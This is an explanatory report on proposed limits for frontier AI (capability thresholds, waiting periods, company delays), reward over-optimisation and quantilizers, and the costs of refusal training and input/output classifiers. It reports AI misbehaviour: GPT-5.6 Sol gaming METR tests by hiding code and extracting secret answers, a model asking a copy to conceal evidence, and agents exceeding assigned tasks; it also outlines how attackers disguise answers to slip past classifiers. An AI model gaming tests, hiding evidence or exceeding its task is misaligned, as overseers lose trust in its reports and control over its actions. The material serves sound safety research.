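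Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published values because those values come from the company's internal code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes, citing TechCrunch. Publishing the test data would let outsiders check the values, but it would also let companies train on the data. An independent auditor would probably have to hold a secret test set and run it at every company.

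thezvi argues that companies should publish their values even if nobody can compare them yet, because the trend within one company's models is already informative. That is a good case for transparency. It doesn't help much with a common ceiling, for which the numbers have to be comparable. Anthropic had published no values by then, and the newsletter suggests that the legal restrictions following its stock market listing may prevent it from doing so before 14 December.

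### Limits relative to people

On 30 November, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman, its president, took up Pachocki's idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the industry to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They think even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable themselves. He thinks society should decide how much smarter AI may become.

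The proposal would use perplexity and other evaluations to set the thresholds. The criteria for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. InfoCom points out that the post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the post's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

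That description is fair, since a limit that has no set value and can always be raised doesn't forbid anything yet. Perplexity also seems poorly suited to a limit defined relative to human ability. A loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code doesn't show whether a model is slightly or vastly better than a person at persuasion, science or anything else, so the limit would have to depend mostly on the other evaluations. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards is more promising, because it could block a particular model if someone other than the developer judged the evidence.

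Amodei published his own proposal on the same day. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds and could block the training or use of a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. He doesn't suggest values for the thresholds either.

Unlike a loss ceiling, a threshold based on tests of abilities would count gains from RL, reasoning and better data. But it would need to specify how much inference compute testers may use. Models in AISI's hacking tests managed much longer tasks with more tokens, so the same model could fall above or below a threshold depending on how many tokens the testers allowed. Tests also go out of date. Pachocki notes that models had largely mastered the benchmarks of GPT-3's time by GPT-4, and he expects perplexity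 to stay informative for longer. The agency would need new tests every year or so, and before a company trained a model, the agency could only forecast its abilities.

### Waiting periods

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work can keep up. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he was worried because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

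In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build it safely. He instead proposed slowing the use of new models in AI research to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Today's models cannot do this, but he thinks they may be able to soon. Earlier in November, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

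Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that this gives human researchers time to study the new model. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones, and to let an agency extend it.

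Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a required 60-day wait for each new model would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because a company can continue its research with its best older model, which is only slightly behind. For example, if the older model lets researchers work at 90% of the speed that the new one would allow, they lose only six days of work during a 60-day wait. Such losses recur with every new model, which is probably why the total delay exceeds 60 days.

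A linear extrapolation from the two results suggests that delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of about six months. This estimate is rough because it relies on one uncertain model, whose forecast could be far off. The mechanism is still convincing, and it suggests that the proposed wait would produce a delay well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much stricter rule that would bar companies from using an AI system for AI research until at least nine months after it was trained.

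A waiting period could still be useful if testers discovered dangerous behaviour during it, but it has to be hard to evade. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), which predates Amodei's second essay, proposes one design. For each version of a model, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. The developer could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, so the developer could not secretly swap in a newer version. The auditor could permit early use in an emergency, such as when a harmful model is already causing damage.

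The developer could keep training the model during the wait. Blocking that too would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. It would also create an overhang, in which algorithms improve during the pause and allow a sudden jump in capability once training resumes. Any pause in training raises the same overhang concern, including a compute cap that later ends. A hash still can't show how a company uses a model internally, so auditors would also need access to the company's records.

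### What companies held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described what they delayed and what it cost them:

| Company | What it held back | When | Its own account of the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Mythos | February to June | It probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | It paid a "real competitive cost" |
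| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January, or later | The delay is "very substantial" |

The account of Mythos is second-hand, from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which cites an October post by Amodei on X. A preview version of Mythos appeared in April, so some people outside Anthropic had access before June. For much of this time, Anthropic could not sell its best model widely, while rivals could sell theirs. But a company that withholds a finished model can still learn from it and use it internally.

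OpenAI says it paused training in September to work on safety and security. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI now uses the episode to argue for common standards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants developers to be able to act cautiously without falling behind.

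Anthropic says it delayed pretraining a new model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment, and that no incident or suspected incident caused the delay. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems during the delay. The company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it stopped the general release of new frontier models.

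At the recent rate of 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic may have lost less than that, because small-scale research continued and the chips meant for pretraining could run other workloads. Moving staff may slow progress more in the long run. Mynavi News reports that dozens of technical employees moved to safety and related work, mostly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, and that more than 100 others will follow.

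*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The government can evidently stop a release quickly without a law on compute, but such intervention is less transparent and less stable than a statute.

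### Can outsiders check a delay?

Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's delay means much. Nobody outside the company saw the original date in November or will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day wait has the same weakness, since Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

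The timing has also made critics suspicious. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, and its prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that an earlier call for a slowdown came only days after the company reportedly filed to list. According to thezvi, the prospectus says that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

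The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. Outside evaluators could provide better evidence. Anthropic agreed in October to have METR assess its models and safety practices, and evaluators with employee-like access could look at training schedules and records of how staff use a new model. But thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI's pause raises the same problem of verification, and the company complains that it doesn't know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

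### What rivals gain

A company that slows down alone falls behind the others by up to the length of its delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI found an average lead of seven months over Chinese developers, and a six-week delay would equal about a fifth of it. If the 60-day wait really delayed American companies by 126 days and Chinese ones not at all, it would use up more than half of that lead.

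Google did not slow down in the same way. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Customers who wanted a new frontier model that autumn could therefore get one from Google. This doesn't prove that Google gained from Anthropic's delay, since Google had presumably planned the releases beforehand.

OpenAI argues for common standards on the grounds that if every leading company followed the same rule, none would lose its place by being careful. But a common rule would affect some companies more than others. A loss ceiling would stop the company in front and let the others catch up. If the ceiling were 0.70, OpenAI, which had already reached 0.76, would have about half as much room to improve as Microsoft, at 0.819. A waiting period would most hurt a company whose newest model is far better than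 its previous one. Leading companies would therefore give up more than their followers, unless they expect to gain from a reputation for safety. Amodei thinks they do, arguing that careful practices attract good employees and push competitors to copy them, a process he calls a "Race to the Top".

thezvi isn't persuaded, because a company that tries to lead on safety by staying at the frontier also pushes its rivals to develop AI faster. The newsletter supports much of Amodei's plan but considers it too weak. Risk reports and audits will achieve little, it argues, unless someone can punish a company that manipulates them. It also sees no explanation of why Amodei believes that developers can build superintelligence safely, or how he would notice in time if he were wrong.

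Others think such limits should not exist. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure because Amodei doesn't explain who would control the officials with power over AI. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and keep out competitors. This second objection is weaker for small companies, which Amodei would exempt, but it could apply to a company just reaching the frontier. The concern about regulators is more serious. An agency that can extend a wait or block a training run has great power over a company's income, and officials could use that power to favour one company over another. A statute with clear criteria and appeals would carry less of this danger than the informal pressure of June, but thresholds without values don't provide clear criteria.

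Neither Washington nor Beijing has been receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This charge has some support, since Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while the United States seeks safety agreements with China.

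## Limits on how hard a system optimises its objective

A developer can also limit how far a system pursues a high score, however much compute it has. This can be useful because the score is usually only a proxy for what the developer wants. More compute raises the score, but past a certain point the gains come from flaws in the measure and the results get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Stopping the system before that point reduces performance, as a compute budget does, but preventing further optimisation beyond it improves the results and saves compute.

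### Why developers use stand-ins

OpenAI wants its models to give helpful and accurate answers, but people have to check answers carefully to tell whether they are. The company therefore trains a reward model, a network that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. OpenAI can then use RL or repeated sampling to get answers with high scores.

Goodhart's law describes the danger: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Another view of quantilizers* gives the example of a paperclip factory, which is usually more useful to its owner if it makes more paperclips, but probably bad for the owner if it makes an extremely high number. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned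 to play a boat-racing game. It went round in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, which earned more points than finishing the race.

### Measuring over-optimisation

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and stood in for the imperfect reward models that developers use in practice. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

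They optimised either by RL or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score.

The amount of optimisation is the distance from the starting model, which researchers measure by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For each answer the optimised model gives, they take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its probability under the starting model, and then they average these logarithms. If the optimised model gives only half of the possible answers, each twice as likely as before, the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69. If nothing has changed, it is zero. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, in their formulas for the gold reward R:

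Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

RL: R = d(a − b log d)

R is the improvement over the starting model. The constant a describes how much optimisation raises the true reward at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain later. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The RL formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

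### Where the true reward peaks

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The true reward is highest where the derivative of R, a − 2bd, is zero. This gives d = a/(2b), with a peak reward of a²/(4b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

| Answers (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
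| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Generating 60,000 answers instead of 147 uses about 400 times as much compute and gives a worse result. Stopping at 10 answers loses only 17% of the possible gain. The proxy score keeps rising as the number of answers increases, so a developer who looks only at that score won't notice that the results are getting worse.

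One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the program returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it returned a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions don't follow the curve neatly. With 30,000 samples, the program returned an answer about potholes whose gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. Most people would surely prefer the sponge, so the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't capture this source of error.

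Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise, because b fell smoothly as they grew. In the example, halving b doubles the peak reward and moves the peak to 24 million answers. In RL the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a small change in b can have a large effect. With a = 1, reducing b from a half to a third moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 55 and raises the peak reward by 81%. Using compute to improve the reward model therefore increases how much optimisation is worth doing.

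Using a larger language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, though the comparison covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately.

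"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes over-optimisation to two main effects. The first is ordinary noise. If the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error that varies just as much, half of any gain in the score is error. The true quality still rises, so this noise can't explain why the gold score, the paper's stand-in for true quality, falls. The paper attributes that fall mostly to the second effect, which is that optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and then give high scores to absurdly long ones.

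### KL divergence as a budget

Developers often subtract a penalty from the score during RL, so that training maximises

score − β × KL

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Others set a maximum KL divergence. Either method works as a budget on optimisation, and neither limits FLOP. A developer could use an enormous amount of compute and still end up close to the starting model.

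In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. If the result holds generally, a KL budget prevents the gold score from declining only when the developer sets the budget near the score's peak, and finding that peak requires some measure of true quality. A budget that suits one method may also be wrong for another, because RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain.

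The right budget depends on how much human feedback the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons between answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. A small K limits the gain because the model can't move far from where it started, and a small M limits it because the comparisons contain no information about answers they don't cover. Once K exceeds about log(pM), the KL budget allows more optimisation than the comparisons can guide.

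Suppose σ is 1 and p is 1%. With 100,000 comparisons, the useful KL budget is about 7.6 and the gain is at most 3.9. With 100 million comparisons, the budget is about 14.5 and the gain is at most 5.4. A thousand times as much feedback roughly doubles the useful KL budget but raises the ceiling on the gain by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with the square root of log M in experiments using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Like the earlier experiments, these used a reward model in place of people.

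### When a KL budget fails

A KL budget limits how much a model changes on average, so it can allow a rare but extreme change. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how common extreme scoring errors are. It treats the score as the sum of true quality and an error. The error is light-tailed if the probability of larger errors falls at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly.

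If an answer has probability p under the starting model, making it appear with probability s adds about s log(s/p) to the KL divergence. Suppose one answer in a million exploits a bug in the scorer and gets a million points, while ordinary answers get about one. A model that gives this answer once in a thousand tries raises the average score by about 1,000, but its KL divergence is only about 0.006, roughly a thirtieth of the divergence from picking the better of two answers. A strict limit on KL divergence would allow this, even though the model's ordinary answers are no better than before. If the scorer's errors were light-tailed, answers with such high scores would be so improbable under the starting model that making them more common would reach the limit.

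Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, some models get arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no more true quality. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, reducing the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure.

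Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Putting the best string they found into 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, a very small gain for a KL divergence of more than 13. This suggests that the bug in the example was not a problem for these two models, but larger systems with other sources of reward could have heavier tails.

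Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either, because in practice the errors are probably related to quality. Gao and colleagues measured falling gold scores, which is evidence of this because independent, light-tailed errors should have let the true reward keep rising. A developer can remove the most extreme errors by capping the score, but the model could still learn to reach the cap by cheating.

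### More compute for RL, judging and sampling

Some newer training methods learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for RL also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

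A developer can also collect fresh human feedback during RL and retrain the reward model on the new kinds of answers that RL produces. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of this raise the final reward by b·d·log k, so going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. It also describes reward models that reason in writing before scoring. These judged answers better than other reward models in validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when developers trained a language model against them. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how much optimisation it can take before its scores become unreliable.

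When the scorer is unreliable, extra sampling at run time causes the same problem as extra training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods including best-of-n, true reward inevitably rises and then falls. It proposes hedging, which means adjusting how strongly the method relies on the score and stopping before the decline.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that gives less weight to an answer's high score when the starting model is very unlikely to produce that answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy with best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but accuracy with the new method did not fall. For a developer who doesn't know at what n accuracy peaks, the new method is better than a fixed limit on the number of samples.

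However, no method can make up for a bad scorer. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the result falls short of a given ideal by at least a quarter of √(Cε²), where ε² is the scorer's average squared error and C measures how rarely the starting model produces the ideal answers. If the ideal is to choose evenly among the best 1% of answers, C is 100. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can be 0.25, no matter how many answers the developer samples.

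### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a stricter limit called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans a competent person might choose and how likely each one is. It ranks the plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 10% if q = 0.1.

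The quantilizer multiplies the probability of each plan in the top fraction by 1/q, so that these probabilities add up to one, and gives all other plans a probability of zero. No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. This limits the quantilizer's expected harm to at most 1/q times that of the trusted plans, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee.

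In an invented example, the scores of a trusted person's plans follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One plan in 10,000 causes 1,000 points of harm that its score leaves out, so the expected harm is 0.1 points per plan.

| Fraction q | Average score | Highest possible expected harm | Guaranteed average after harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (imitation) | 50.0 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
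| 10% | 67.5 | 1 | 66.5 |
| 3% | 72.7 | 3.3 | 69.3 |
| 1% | 76.7 | 10 | 66.7 |
| 0.1% | 83.7 | 100 | −16.3 |

Choosing from the top 10% instead of the top 0.1% reduces the highest possible harm a hundredfold and lowers the average score by about 16 points. The best guarantee in the table comes from choosing from the top 3%. To find that value, a developer has to estimate the expected harm of the trusted plans, which may be difficult if the harm is rare.

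More compute doesn't weaken a quantilizer's guarantee. Ranking a million plans instead of a thousand finds the top 1% more accurately, but it still makes no plan more than 100 times as likely. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, so its guarantee weakens as n grows. Best-of-100 has the same bound as the 1% quantilizer, but its average score in the example would be slightly lower, about 75.1.

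A quantilizer also handles the scoring bug better than a KL budget does. If the top 1% contained the answer that exploits the bug, the quantilizer would give that answer once in 10,000 tries. The model that followed a KL budget gave it ten times as often, although its KL divergence was only about 1/800 of the quantilizer's.

### Objections to quantilizers

One objection is that the human plans in the trusted distribution are reasonably safe but may not be good enough for the task. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model as the source of actions. To get better actions, a developer might ask the model to imitate very capable agents, but their actions are riskier and could include those of deceptive systems. The guarantee would then limit expected harm only to a multiple of an unknown and perhaps large amount.

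According to the post, quantilizers are also unlikely to be competitive. Choosing from the top 1% of actions provides only 6.6 bits of optimisation (the base-2 logarithm of 100), and a developer has to generate about 100 actions to get one that good. Training a bigger model for longer would probably improve performance more. Quantilization was meant as a safer replacement for a system that maximises its score, so some loss of performance is part of the design, but a company under competitive pressure would have little reason to accept that loss.

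The guarantee also weakens over many steps. If a system chooses each of 20 successive actions from the better half, a sequence can become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as it would be without this selection. Ranking complete plans avoids this, but the system must then plan everything in advance. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

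Another objection is that any system that needs only a good enough score might build a maximiser to get it. A quantilizer would rarely do this if such a plan is very unlikely under its trusted distribution, so this objection is weaker than the others.

Carey found that a quantilizer has no guarantee if its score leaves out large benefits as well as harms. The trusted plans can then be fine on average even though some are disastrous, and the quantilizer may pick mostly disastrous ones. Only imitation still has a guarantee in this case.

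Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a jumping robot earned points for leaning forward, so an RL agent learned to lean over and fall. The quantilizers beat the RL agents on all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only with the jumping robot, at q = 1%. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in a pinball game where the theoretical guarantee applied. These were small experiments with imperfect learners, but they give little reason to expect large gains.

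### How cheating changed the results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Test scores are also proxies, and in June 2026 reward hacking made the 50% time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI capability, nearly useless for a leading model. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

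METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
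| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging whether the model does the work as instructed, but the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success mostly measures skill at exploiting the tests. Excluding the cheating attempts removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. By the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes. Under a law with a capability threshold of 40 hours, the scoring rule alone could determine whether the model was legal.

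METR concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI supplied part of this evidence and had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. METR notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the model's cheating rate isn't fixed.

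Fewer detected cases of cheating in a later model would not necessarily mean that it cheats less. OpenAI reported internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore worries that further training could teach models to evade detection instead of behaving better, and says outsiders can't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

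## Guards around a deployed model and what they cost

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, check its inputs and outputs with classifiers, restrict the tools and networks it can reach, and reserve some abilities for vetted customers. Refusal training can make the model worse. Classifiers use compute and block some harmless requests, and access limits keep people from using abilities that the model still has.

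### Refusal training and the alignment tax

In refusal training, a developer pairs harmful questions with refusals and adjusts the model's weights until it refuses such questions by itself. These adjustments can also affect everything else the model does, and researchers call the resulting loss in performance the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so the tax is negative if the model improves.

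*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to Askell and colleagues in 2021. Early measurements looked at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the survey *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was merging the model from before RLHF with the one from after, but a slight loss remained.

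Reasoning models can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the s1 reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. One dataset, DirectRefusal, gave a short fixed thought and a flat refusal, while the other, SafeChain, included long written reasoning. They then measured the model's average accuracy on three maths and science tests, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

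| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before it learned to reason. The training took only ten minutes on eight chips, so the drawback was almost entirely lost accuracy. Results varied on two other models. With SafeChain, one model lost only 1 point on GPQA, the science test, but still gave harmful answers 42% of the time, down from 51%. The other lost 8 points and became no safer.

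Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment is a harsh test, because the safety data contained no maths problems to help the model maintain its skills and no harmless questions for it to answer. DeepSeek, by contrast, says it trained its R1 model for harmlessness and reasoning together in a final stage of RL. One of the three tests in the experiment, AIME, also has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 13% amounts to eight problems.

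Several papers from 2026 try to reduce the tax:

- *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* constrains each adjustment so that it should do little damage to general performance.
- *SAVeR²* (2026) uses RL with rewards that a program can check, and selects training questions of moderate difficulty.
- *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic alignment data during pretraining and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

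*Mitigating Safety Tax* also describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. Huang and colleagues guess that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own output. That would explain the one-point loss, because a closely related model generated the SafeChain data.

Some papers dispute that a safety tax is inevitable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The size of the tax also depends on the baseline. The SafeChain model scored 7 points below the reasoning model it came from but 15.5 points above the model from before reasoning training. The large losses in "Safety Tax" are therefore good evidence that careless refusal training does a lot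 of damage to a model's abilities, but weak evidence about how much ability a well-funded laboratory has to give up.

### Classifiers on questions and answers

A classifier is a separate program that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. It doesn't change the main model's weights, so it can't make the model worse at maths. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to defend against universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model to answer nearly all harmful questions in a field. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. A language model then generates examples of both kinds, and the developers train classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's input, and another scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score passes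 a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for ordinary use. A later version, which was not part of that human test, refused over 95% of attacks in automated tests, compared with 14% without classifiers. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to inference compute.

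For a company with a fixed amount of compute, using an extra 23.7% per request means serving about 19% fewer requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cut this overhead sharply. It also closed a gap in the older system, whose output classifier did not receive the question, so attackers could have the model disguise its answer to look innocent on its own. Such disguises can also make the model less accurate. Two attacks of this general kind reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74% to 49% and 32%. The new classifier reads the question and answer together, which made it better at catching attacks but required 50% more compute than the older system.

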